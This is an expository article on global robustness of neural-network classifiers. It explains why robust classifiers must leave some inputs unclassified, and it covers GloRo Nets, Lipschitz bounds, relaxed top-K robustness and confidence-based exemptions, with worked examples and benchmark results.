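# Global robustness of classifiers and the inputs they leave unclassified

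## Why a globally robust classifier must leave some inputs unclassified

A classifier is a program that sorts data, such as images or sensor readings, into a fixed list of classes. It is globally robust if no small change to any possible input switches its answer from one class to another. Researchers began to seek this property after the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network mislabels because someone has altered them by an amount a person would not notice. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied the property with vehicles in mind, using as their test case a family of networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing.

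Global robustness, taken literally, is impossible for any classifier that uses two or more classes on ordinary continuous inputs. The proof takes a few lines and involves no neural networks. The literature contains many conflicting definitions of global robustness because each relaxes the literal property in a different way to make it attainable.

### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier computes a score (often called a logit in machine-learning papers) for each class from an input $x$ and answers with the class that has the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie, so the margin is zero, and the answer changes from one side of it to the other. Many networks also pass their scores through the softmax function, which turns scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$ into positive numbers $e^{s_i}/\sum_j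 e^{s_j}$ that add up to one. The largest of these is the network's confidence. A network with confidence 0.9 is not guaranteed to be right nine times out of ten, even though confidence looks like a probability.

To call a change small one needs a way to measure it. For inputs that consist of $n$ numbers the usual choice is an $\ell_p$ norm,

$$\|x-x'\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i-x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

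With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single number, so an image can change in every pixel and still be close to the original if no pixel changes by much. The letter ε stands for the largest change that a robustness property covers, and the ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within ε of it.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier small enough to check by hand. It takes a single number $x$ and computes two scores, $x$ and 0. It classifies the input as positive if $x \ge 0$ and negative otherwise, so the boundary is at 0. The margin between the scores is $|x|$, and the confidence is the logistic function of the margin, $1/(1+e^{-|x|})$. The confidence is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.75 at $|x|=\ln 3\approx 1.10$, and about 0.95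 at $|x|=3$.

### From one input to all inputs

Most verification work concerns local robustness. A classifier $F$ is locally robust at a chosen input $x_0$ if it gives one answer on the whole ε-ball around $x_0$:

$$\forall x:\quad \|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x)=F(x_0).$$

With ε = 1, the one-number classifier is locally robust at 1.4, since every number from 0.4 to 2.4 is positive, but not at 0.4, since the ball around 0.4 includes negative numbers down to −0.6.

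A local guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of radius ε around the input that was checked. Katz and colleagues objected that a result at one point need not carry over to unchecked points, and that a sensible ε varies from point to point, because an input near the border between two classes should tolerate less change than one deep inside a class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, add that the input space usually has too many dimensions for any practical number of these neighbourhoods to cover it.

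The obvious remedy is to require the same thing of every input at once:

$$\forall x,x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x)=F(x').$$

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can meet this definition of global robustness, which they call "apparently sensible".

### The walk from class A to class B

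Take an input $a$ to which the classifier gives class A and an input $b$ to which it gives class B. Draw the straight line from $a$ to $b$ and divide it into $n$ equal steps, with $n$ at least $\|b-a\|/\varepsilon$, so that no step is longer than ε. The walk visits the inputs

$$x_i = a+\tfrac{i}{n}(b-a),\qquad i=0,1,\dots,n.$$

Consecutive points on the walk lie within ε of each other, so the definition implies that $F(x_0)=F(x_1)$, $F(x_1)=F(x_2)$, and so on up to $F(x_n)$. Since $F(x_0)$ is A and $F(x_n)$ is B, A must equal B, which means the classifier has only one class.

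A smaller ε makes the walk longer but does not remove the problem. Suppose the inputs are grey-scale images with brightnesses between 0 and 1, and each step can change a pixel by at most ε = 0.1. No pixel differs by more than 1 between any two images, so ten steps are enough to get from any picture of a 3 to any picture of a 7. If the classifier tells the two apart, its answer must change during at least one of those steps. For the one-number classifier with ε = 1, the answer changes between −1 and 0 on the walk −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3.

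The argument does not depend on scores, layers or training, so it holds for a decision tree as much as for a network. Even a classifier that never errs fails the definition. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) makes the same point, noting that even a perfect classifier divides the input space into regions and that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a border. A violation of the direct definition therefore does not prove a mistake, because two neighbouring inputs have different correct answers if the true border between two classes runs between them.

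Izza and Marques-Silva fit a linear classifier to five training points on a line. The boundary falls at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point is 0.7. If robustness is checked only at the training points, the classifier is robust for every ε below 0.0054, but at the boundary it isn't robust for any ε. From this, Izza and Marques-Silva draw the harsher conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are futile, and that any classifier a verification contest reports as locally robust is not actually locally robust. This goes too far, because a certificate for the input 0.7 is a true statement about 0.7, and the impossibility proof doesn't refute it. The error would be to infer a claim about all inputs from the certified ones.

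### Where the proof does not apply

The proof assumes only that steps of at most ε can lead from any input to any other. This is always possible in a connected space, meaning one without gaps. (The set of inputs that such steps can reach from $a$ contains every input within ε of any of its members, so it could end only at a gap.) The space of all images with real-valued pixels is connected, and so is a box of continuous sensor readings.

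The result changes when neighbouring inputs are more than ε apart. Izza and Marques-Silva consider categorical features, such as blood group, and measure distance by the number of features that differ. If ε is below 1, each input is the only one in its ball, so every classifier is trivially globally robust. If ε is at least 1, global robustness is again impossible, because $a$ can be turned into $b$ by changing one feature at a time. The same applies to digital images. If a pixel has 256 brightness levels between 0 and 1, its brightness changes in steps of 1/255, about 0.004. Every classifier trivially meets the definition when ε is smaller than that step, and no classifier with two classes can meet it otherwise.

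When inputs mix continuous and categorical features, a classifier can pass a global robustness check without giving every input the same class. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, describe two earlier verification methods that divide the input space by its categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. Small steps still connect the inputs within each part, so a classifier passes only if it gives them all the same class, which means the categorical features alone decide the class. This restricts the methods to questions of fairness, as Athavale and colleagues point out, because in a typical robustness problem continuous features must be able to change the class by themselves.

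The impossibility would vanish if only meaningful inputs counted and those of different classes lay more than ε apart, as pictures of a 3 and pictures of a 7 might, with only noise between them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen consider this restriction but note that it would require a formal description of the meaningful inputs, which in general nobody has.

Whether a classifier can be robust on all inputs also depends on the kind of change. No non-trivial classifier can keep its answer on all inputs if repeated changes can carry any input to any other, as changes within an ε-ball can on a connected space. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state that the impossibility holds for any non-trivial perturbation, and the perturbations they study include brightness shifts, translations and a black square over the centre of the image. This seems too strong for the black square, because a classifier that uses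 only a corner pixel gives the same answer with or without the square and can still assign two classes.

### The gap between two classes

On a connected space, a classifier that outputs two different classes can be globally robust only if it can also answer "no class", written ⊥. Global robustness then has a weaker requirement, that two inputs within ε of each other must not receive two different classes, though either may receive ⊥. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proposed this version.

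If the walk from $a$ to $b$ is continuous instead of made in discrete steps, it has a last point where the classifier answers A. Over the next ε of the walk, the classifier cannot answer A again, nor any other class, because that last point is within ε, so it must answer ⊥. Every route from class A to another class therefore includes a stretch at least ε long on which the classifier gives no class.

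With ε = 1, the one-number classifier leaves the smallest range of inputs unclassified if it answers ⊥ from −0.5 to 0.5 and the usual class elsewhere. Positive and negative answers then lie more than 1 apart. The gap doubles if every input that receives a class must also be locally robust with radius ε under the original classifier. Two balls of radius ε with different answers cannot overlap, so their centres lie more than 2ε apart, as Leino and colleagues prove. In the example, the classifier must then answer ⊥ between −1 and 1.

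Leino and colleagues point out that a classifier also satisfies the relaxed definition if it always returns ⊥. A claim of global robustness in this sense therefore means little unless we also know how many inputs the classifier still assigns to a class.

### Four meanings of "unclassified"

Researchers call the inputs in the gap rejected, uncertified, low-confidence or out of scope. These terms cover four different situations, all of which the one-number classifier with ε = 1 can illustrate.

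The simplest way to leave an input unclassified is to output an explicit ⊥, meaning "no class". With the gap from −0.5 to 0.5, the deployed system outputs ⊥ at $x=0.3$, so the person or program that receives the output can detect that the input was not classified.

A prediction below a confidence threshold still carries a label. With the threshold τ at 0.75, the network's answer at $x=0.9$ is "positive" with confidence 0.71, which is too low because the confidence exceeds 0.75 only when $|x| > \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Any decision to withhold that answer is made outside the network. Athavale and colleagues (2026) have in mind a system that rejects such answers or refers them to a human. Without such a system, the user receives "positive".

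An input may also lack a certificate because the verifier was too weak to produce one. The one-number classifier is locally robust at 1.4, but suppose a verifier assumes that the margin can change by up to 2 per unit of input, when the true rate is 1. It can then certify only inputs with a margin above 2, which excludes 1.4. Loose bounds like this are common. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that verifiers which overestimate the range of a network's outputs raise false alarms, which are pairs of inputs that appear to violate the property but do not. Leino and colleagues' network turns a missing certificate into an explicit output, because it returns ⊥ wherever its built-in bound fails to certify the input, whether or not another class is near.

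Finally, an input may fall outside a specification's precondition. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require a stable answer only for inputs whose margin reaches a threshold δ. If δ is 1.2, the one-number classifier meets the requirement, and the switch from "positive" at 0.9 to "negative" at −0.1 does not count as a violation. But the threshold is not part of the classifier, which answers "positive" at both 0.9 and 9. A user who has not read the specification cannot know that the guarantee covers only the answer at 9.

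### A property of pairs

Local and global robustness also differ in what it takes to expose a violation, a distinction made earlier in computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements, such as secure information flow, that properties of single runs cannot express. Some of these are k-safety properties, which *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines as those whose violation never involves more than k runs. Non-interference, a standard 2-safety example that appears in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022), requires any two runs that agree on the low-security inputs to produce the same observable output. Detecting that a secret influenced the output therefore means comparing two runs that differ only in the secret.

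Global robustness is a 2-safety property, meaning that refuting it takes two runs of the network. A run is the record of the network's values from the first layer to the last, and in a deterministic network the input determines all of them. Local robustness at 0.4 can be refuted with one run, in which the classifier answers "negative" at −0.4, because the reference answer "positive" is given. Refuting global robustness takes the runs at both 0.4 and −0.4, because neither answer is a fault by itself. An operator who sees only individual answers therefore cannot tell whether one is part of a violation.

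The same feature makes proofs harder. Fukuda and colleagues point out that global robustness leaves two inputs free to vary, where local robustness leaves only one. To handle both inputs, Katz and colleagues encoded two copies of the network, one for each input, and used a solver to search for two inputs within ε of each other on which the copies' outputs differ by too much.

They asked how far the copies' scores disagreed, whereas the direct definition compares labels. Comparing scores is one of several ways to define global robustness. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, analysed more than 400 papers on robustness and found no agreed definition of global robustness. The draft standard they cite, ISO/IEC 24029-2, distinguishes local from global robustness only in broad terms, with local robustness covering behaviour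 in specific regions of the input space and global robustness covering behaviour across all of it. The competing definitions they list include the limit on score changes, the ⊥ output, the smallest margin that guarantees a stable answer, and statistics of local robustness over many test inputs. The field was still divided in 2026, when Athavale and colleagues proposed a new definition that depends on confidence in June and Fukuda and colleagues published a verifier for the limit on score changes in August.

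## Giving the classifier an explicit "no class" output

A classifier can leave inputs unclassified by returning an extra output, ⊥, that means "no class". Leino and colleagues build a network that returns ⊥ wherever a built-in test fails to show that all nearby inputs get the same class.

With this design, the guarantee covers every input the system will receive, including untested ones, and anyone who sees an output knows whether the guarantee applies to it. The test takes little more computation than the network itself, so no separate verifier has to run. The extra output is also present during training, so the network can learn to return it less often. Leino and colleagues observe that returning ⊥ amounts in practice to running a local robustness check on every input and withholding the predictions that fail, so an operator who would accept only certified predictions loses nothing.

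### When two answers agree

The formal definition rests on a looser notion of agreement between answers:

$$c_1 \overset{\bot}{=} c_2 \quad\text{if}\quad c_1=c_2 \ \text{ or }\ c_1=\bot \ \text{ or }\ c_2=\bot.$$

A classifier $F$ is then ε-globally robust if

$$\forall x_1,x_2:\quad \|x_1-x_2\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1)\overset{\bot}{=}F(x_2).$$

This definition differs from the direct one, which no useful classifier can meet, only in the relation on the right. The new relation isn't transitive, because A agrees with ⊥ and ⊥ agrees with B, but A does not agree with B. The impossibility proof used transitivity to chain together the equal answers along a walk from class A to class B. With the new relation, a chain that passes through ⊥ does not show that its two ends agree.

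The definition doesn't specify how the classifier decides where to return ⊥. One could take any network, run a verifier on each input, and return ⊥ whenever the verifier fails to prove local robustness with radius ε/2. Leino and colleagues rejected this approach because they needed a test fast enough to build into the network. Most verifiers take several orders of magnitude longer than the network takes to classify an input, and they run out of time or memory on moderately large image networks.

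### Building the network

The test uses a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose that for the score $f_i$ of each class $i$ we know a number $K_i$ such that

$$|f_i(x_1)-f_i(x_2)|\le K_i\,\|x_1-x_2\| \quad\text{for all } x_1,x_2.$$

Within the ε-ball around an input, score $i$ can then move by at most $K_i\varepsilon$.

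Let $j$ be the class with the highest score at $x$. In the worst case a small change to the input lowers the winning score by $K_j\varepsilon$ and raises the score of some rival $i$ by $K_i\varepsilon$. The winner is safe if it leads the rival by more than the sum of the two. Leino and colleagues therefore give ⊥ a score of its own,

$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\neq j}\,\{f_i(x)+(K_i+K_j)\varepsilon\},$$

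and append it to the others. The enlarged network, which they call a GloRo Net (for "globally robust"), answers with the highest score as usual, and a tie goes to ⊥.

Take three classes with scores 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and let every $K$ be 1. With ε = 0.5, the second class contributes 2.5 + (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 3.5 and the third contributes 2.0, so the ⊥ score is 3.5 and the network returns class 1. With ε = 1, the ⊥ score rises to 4.5, which exceeds 4.0, so the network returns ⊥. The answer changes at ε = 0.75, half the margin of 1.5. A class other than the runner-up can also set the ⊥ score. If the third class had $K=6$, it would contribute 1.0 + (1 + 6) × 0.5 = 4.5 at ε = 0.5, and the network would return ⊥ because that class's score, though low, could rise quickly.

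In the one-number classifier, the scores are $x$ and 0, so their constants are 1 and 0. With a radius of 0.5 in the construction, the ⊥ score for a positive input is 0.5, so the network outputs "positive" only if $x>0.5$. For a negative input, the winning score is 0 and the ⊥ score is $x+0.5$, so the network outputs "negative" only if $x<-0.5$. The ⊥ region runs from −0.5 to 0.5, which is the smallest gap that global robustness allows at ε = 1.

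Two short proofs show that this always works. The first establishes that any answer other than ⊥ is locally robust. If the network answers $j$ at $x$, then $f_j(x)$ exceeds the ⊥ score, and for every rival $i$ and every $x'$ within ε of $x$,

$$f_i(x')\le f_i(x)+K_i\varepsilon< f_j(x)-K_j\varepsilon\le f_j(x').$$

Class $j$ therefore still has the highest of the original scores at $x'$. The network may return ⊥ there, but without the ⊥ score it would return $j$.

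Global robustness at ε follows if we build the network with radius ε/2. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are within ε of each other, and the network assigns them classes $c_1$ and $c_2$, neither of them ⊥. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so by the first proof the underlying classifier assigns both $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the midpoint. It assigns only one class to each input, so $c_1=c_2$.

A GloRo Net built with radius ε is therefore globally robust at 2ε. Published accuracies for these networks are reported at ε, so the guaranteed distance between two differently classified inputs is twice the quoted radius.

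The sum $K_i+K_j$ is often too cautious, because it assumes that one and the same change to the input makes the winner fall at its full rate and the rival rise at its full rate. Leino and colleagues avoid this in practice by bounding the difference $f_j-f_i$ directly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks of this type, give the version that later work mostly uses. If the whole list of scores, taken as a vector, moves by at most $L$ per unit of straight-line distance, then the difference between two scores moves by at most $\sqrt2\,L$, and the prediction is safe within a radius of

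$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For scores 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 with $L=1$, this gives 1.5/1.414 ≈ 1.06, so the network can output class 1 at ε = 1, whereas it had to return ⊥ when the bound used the sum of separate constants. This bound requires a stronger assumption, since a limit of 1 on each score does not imply a limit of 1 on all of them together.

### Where the constants come from

Nearly every feed-forward network has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Leino and colleagues bound it layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Between these layers the network applies simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never moves two inputs further apart. The whole network therefore cannot stretch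 a distance by more than the product of the spectral norms:

$$K\le \|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_k\|.$$

The power method finds each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector's growth rate settles. The weights don't change after training, so each norm needs to be calculated only once for all future inputs.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can greatly overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The pair leaves every input unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the constant is still 1 but the product is about a million. The proofs remain valid with an overestimate, but the margin an input needs to receive a class is proportional to the bound,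 so the ⊥ region grows with the bound.

This is the more serious of the two objections to the approach. Leino and colleagues attribute it to Huster and colleagues (2018), who saw poor results on handwritten digits when they trained a small network with a penalty on its weights. Leino and colleagues responded by using the network's own ⊥ outputs to guide training.

### Training against ⊥

An ordinary training label has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. A GloRo Net's label has an extra 0 at the end for ⊥, so ⊥ is never the correct answer. Standard training then penalises the network on an example unless the correct class beats both its rivals and the ⊥ score, meaning that the prediction is correct and demonstrably robust. The network can lower the penalty by widening the margin or by becoming less steep. Multiplying all its scores by ten does not help, because that also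 multiplies the Lipschitz constants by ten, whereas softmax confidence does rise when the scores are scaled up. Leino and colleagues got somewhat better results from a loss with separate terms for correctness and robustness and a weight to balance them.

The same rule deals with the simpler objection that a classifier which always returns ⊥ is globally robust. Such a classifier would get every training example wrong, and its verified-robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified as locally robust, would be zero. Leino and colleagues therefore base their claim on both the definition and a VRA figure. They hope that a well-trained network will return ⊥ only on inputs unlike the data it is meant for. They can use VRA to check this on test inputs, but not on the rest of the input space.

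### Whether one constant can serve every input

A local Lipschitz constant limits a network's rate of change only within the ε-ball around one input. It can be far smaller than the global constant, which covers the whole input space, because the network's output may change quickly in one region and barely at all around most photographs. Researchers before 2021 had concluded that global constants were too large to certify anything useful. Local constants take more computation, however, because each new input needs its own calculation.

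Leino and colleagues prove that using a global constant need not mean certifying fewer inputs. For any finite set of inputs that some network can certify with its local constants, there is another classifier that gives the same answers on those inputs and certifies all of them with one global constant.

The proof constructs this classifier. Certified inputs with different answers lie more than 2ε apart, for the reason given earlier. Assign every point in the space to the nearest certified input, and draw a border wherever the answer changes from one neighbourhood to the next. For two classes, let the new score be

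$$g(x)=\pm\frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the border}}{\varepsilon},$$

with the sign showing which class $x$ belongs to. The distance to a border changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so $g$ has a global constant of at most $1/\varepsilon$ and an input needs $|g(x)|>1$ for certification. Any point on the border is equally far from two certified inputs with different answers, and no other certified input is nearer. As those two are more than 2ε apart, the border is more than ε away from all of them, and each has $|g|>1$. With ε = 1 and certified inputs at −1.4 and 1.4, the border is at 0 and $g(x)=x$, which is the one-number classifier again.

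The theorem does little more than remove an objection in principle. The classifier it constructs memorises a list of inputs and gives every other input the same output as its nearest neighbour on the list, so it may do badly on new data. Leino and colleagues add that training might never find such a network and that, even if it did, the product of spectral norms might overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant.

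### The results of 2021

They tested GloRo Nets on three standard image datasets, measuring changes by straight-line distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. For MNIST, the larger of the two radii was ε = 1.58, enough to change every pixel by about 14 of its 256 brightness levels. For the other two datasets, the radius was 36/255, or about 0.141. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is less than one brightness level per colour value.

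The GloRo Nets reached a VRA of 62.8% on MNIST, 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The best of the deterministic methods that Leino and colleagues reran or compared in detail reached 47.9%, 51.3% and 20.1%, though two other methods reported slightly higher VRAs on CIFAR-10, 58.7% and 59.1%. The GloRo Net certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, had a higher VRA of 64.2% but took more than ten hours.

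Attacks on the same networks indicate how much of the ⊥ region might come from loose bounds. When Leino and colleagues searched for harmful changes within ε, the network still classified 81.9% of the MNIST digits correctly. The true share of correct and robust digits therefore lies between 62.8% and 81.9%, and up to 19% of the test set may have received ⊥ without being close to another class. On CIFAR-10 the range is 58.4% to 69.2%.

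They also searched for the steepest place in each network, which gives a lower limit on its true constant. The lower limit was 83% of the computed bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. If it were the true constant on CIFAR-10, the VRA would rise from 58% to 64% with no change to the network. The bounds for networks with ordinary training were several orders of magnitude larger, so training against ⊥ had removed most of the excess.

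### Tighter bounds and larger networks

Later work reduced the looseness that comes from the layers themselves by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. If every layer uses one, no layer stretches a vector that the next will shrink, and the product of spectral norms is exactly 1. The matrices then no longer make the bound loose, although the simple functions between the layers still can.

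Early attempts added a penalty that pulled the weights towards orthogonality during training, but Brau and colleagues explain that the weights became only approximately orthogonal. Most later networks use a formula that converts any table of numbers into an orthogonal matrix, or at least into one with spectral norm no greater than 1. The conversion has to run at every training step, which takes a lot of computation in large networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead started from orthogonal matrices and adjusted them only by small rotations. This kept the matrices orthogonal up to a small error, which the researchers corrected once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with plain shifts of the image. They had proved that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only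 if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign.

These savings allowed networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer. The table gives VRA in per cent at ε = 36/255 for networks trained without synthetic images. The GloRo figures come from Leino and colleagues, and the others come from a comparison by Hu and colleagues. Their comparison includes LiResNet, a 2023 design, and BRONet, which Lai and colleagues presented in 2025.

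| Network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net | 58.4 | 22.4 | – |
| LiResNet | 69.8 | 26.2 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 70.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 |
| LipNeXt | 73.2 | 35.0 | 41.2 |

With synthetic images added to the training set, LipNeXt reached a VRA of 81.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3% for the design behind BRONet. At three times the radius, LipNeXt's VRA fell to 55.8%. Its lead on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is smaller than it appears in the table, because BRONet reached 40.7% with synthetic images and LipNeXt was trained without them on that dataset. At ε = 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt scored 22.4% and LiResNet 14.2%, but LipNeXt has about forty times as many parameters.

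Adding the ⊥ score turns any of these networks into a GloRo Net, since the Lipschitz constant is known. VRA alone does not determine how often a network would output ⊥. The largest LipNeXt network classifies 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, and 41.2% of the images are both classified correctly and certified at ε = 36/255. It would therefore output ⊥ on at least 15.8% of the images, and on as many as 58.8% if all its wrong answers also failed certification.

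Little of this progress has extended to transformers, the architecture of large language models. Their central operation, attention, multiplies the input by itself, so it has no Lipschitz constant, meaning no limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Researchers have built substitutes for attention that have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of the image networks above.

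### Rounding errors

The proofs treat scores as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as it actually runs has no Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether the conservative bounds leave enough slack to absorb these small errors. The test used a certifier that applies the same margin check in exact arithmetic and that its developers had formally proved correct.

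On three image networks, Murray found certified inputs with a differently classified neighbour inside the certified radius. These radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, his search found no failures among the test images. He then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding the large numbers loses part of the signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. The same change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

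These pairs refute local certificates. They break global robustness in the ⊥ sense only if the second image also receives a class, which Murray's search did not require. But the proof of global robustness depends on the local certificates, so it fails too. To fix this, Murray keeps the exact-arithmetic constant and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ε-ball. An input then needs a slightly larger margin. This lowered VRA only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where further measurements of the network recovered most of the loss.

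The power method has a related weakness, because it approaches the spectral norm from below and the proofs require an upper bound. Leino and colleagues run it until it converges. Murray uses a different procedure that approaches the norm from above, and also tracks its rounding error.

### Classes that legitimately adjoin

A band of ⊥ between two classes makes sense if confusing them is always a fault, but Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, describe cases where it is not. A photograph may show two subjects and carry one label, and mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is a forgivable error. One of their examples is EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images in ten classes, where images labeled "highway" often show the surrounding fields. A band of ⊥ between "highway" and "annual crop" would therefore cover many real images.

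They let the classifier answer with a set of classes. Write $F^k(x)$ for the set of the $k$ classes with the highest scores. A classifier is top-k robust at $x$ if this set stays the same throughout the ε-ball. That alone does not relax local robustness, since an input can pass for $k=1$ and fail for $k=2$. If all the constants are 1 and ε = 0.5, a set is safe when the lowest score inside it exceeds the highest score outside it by more than 1. Scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 2.0 then pass for the top class alone but not for the top two. Leino and Fredrikson therefore ask only that some size of set should work, up to a chosen maximum $K$ (here a number of classes, not a Lipschitz constant):

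$$\exists k\le K\;\;\forall x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;F^k(x)=F^k(x').$$

The formula in their paper allows a different $k$ for each $x'$, which is a weaker condition, but their network satisfies the version given here. They call the property relaxed top-K robustness. Scores of 4.0, 3.5 and 1.0 would give ⊥ in an ordinary GloRo Net at ε = 0.5, because the first two are too close. With $K=2$ the network can output "class 1 or class 2", since both lead the third class by more than 1. It returns ⊥ only if no permitted set passes.

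The midpoint argument also applies if the network is built with radius ε/2 and outputs sets for two inputs within ε of each other. Both sets must be top sets at the midpoint, so one of them contains the other. Inputs labeled "A" can therefore lie next to inputs labeled "A or B", which can lie next to inputs labeled "B", and a path from A to B need not pass through ⊥. Inputs labeled only "A" and inputs labeled only "B" still cannot be within ε of each other.

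When Leino and Fredrikson allowed sets of up to three classes on EuroSAT, the share of test images that received ⊥ fell from 20.4% to 7.3%. The standard network returned ⊥ for 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those. With sets of up to five classes, the share of ⊥ fell from 64.0% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 63.9% to 44.7% on Tiny-ImageNet.

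VRA also rose, from 74.9% to 90.8% on EuroSAT, but the two figures measure different things. The relaxed version counts an image as correct if the right class is in the largest set that the network can certify. If that set could include all ten classes, every image would pass, and the answer would be as uninformative as ⊥. Some of the improvement is still real, because on CIFAR-100 the relaxed network certified a single class for 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected. Training for the easier goal therefore seems to have helped with the original one.

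A certificate of either kind also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. On Tiny-ImageNet, the standard network returned ⊥ for 63.9% of the test images and a correct, certified class for 22.4%, so it gave the remaining 13.7% a wrong class that no small change to the image would alter.

Some groupings are more excusable than others, so Leino and Fredrikson also let the designer list which classes may share an answer, which they call affinity robustness. On EuroSAT, they allowed any class to combine with "highway" and "river", and the two kinds of crop to combine with each other. This raised VRA to 81.9%, a little under half of the gain from unrestricted sets of three. On CIFAR-100, whose classes come in twenty groups of five related ones, 78% of the sets that the unrestricted network certified already fell within a single group, although its training did not use the groups. The same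 method applies to ACAS Xu, where the aim is to rule out particular wrong advisories near a given input. An affinity GloRo Net certifies this in one pass through the network, whereas earlier formal methods took hours on smaller networks.

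## Exempting inputs classified with low confidence

One can write the exemption into the specification, the property to be proved about the classifier, instead of adding a ⊥ output. The classifier still assigns a class to every input, but the specification requires that class to be stable only where the confidence or the margin is high enough. This exempts a zone around the decision boundary.

This approach suits existing networks because it needs no special layers or training. But it requires a separate proof of the property for each network, which takes far more computation than the test built into a GloRo Net.

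### Detectors that attackers try to evade

The idea comes from computer security. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen, Liao and colleagues trained detectors for Twitter spam and for cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. They wanted guarantees that cover all inputs, because an attacker can choose inputs unlike any in the test set.

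Attackers of this kind change whichever features are easy to change, by as much as they like, and have no reason to make tiny changes to every feature. A cryptojacking site can rename its hash function to evade a detector that looks for known names, but it cannot as easily give up WebAssembly, the browser technology that makes mining fast. Chen and colleagues call a feature low-cost if an attacker can change it with almost no time, effort or money.

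Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score, where 0 or more means "malicious", and let $p(x)$ be the probability of "malicious" that the detector computes from the score, for example with the logistic function. The high confidence property then covers every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in low-cost features:

$$p(x)\ge\tau \;\Rightarrow\; s(x')\ge 0.$$

For cryptojacking, Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.98 and treated only the hash-function feature as low-cost. If the detector assigns a page at least a 98% probability of being malicious, changing that feature cannot make the detector classify the page as benign. The property does not restrict changes from "benign" to "malicious".

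Chen and colleagues exempt inputs classified with low confidence to improve accuracy, not because the impossibility proof requires it. Changes to low-cost features cannot turn every input into every other, so a detector could keep such changes from affecting its classifications by ignoring those features. But low-cost features help catch attackers who make no effort to hide, and the exemption lets these features determine the classification of pages near the decision boundary.

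A second property, redundancy, divides the low-cost features into groups and requires an attacker to change at least one feature in every group to reverse a high-confidence detection.

Chen and colleagues define three other properties that restrict the score and exempt no inputs:

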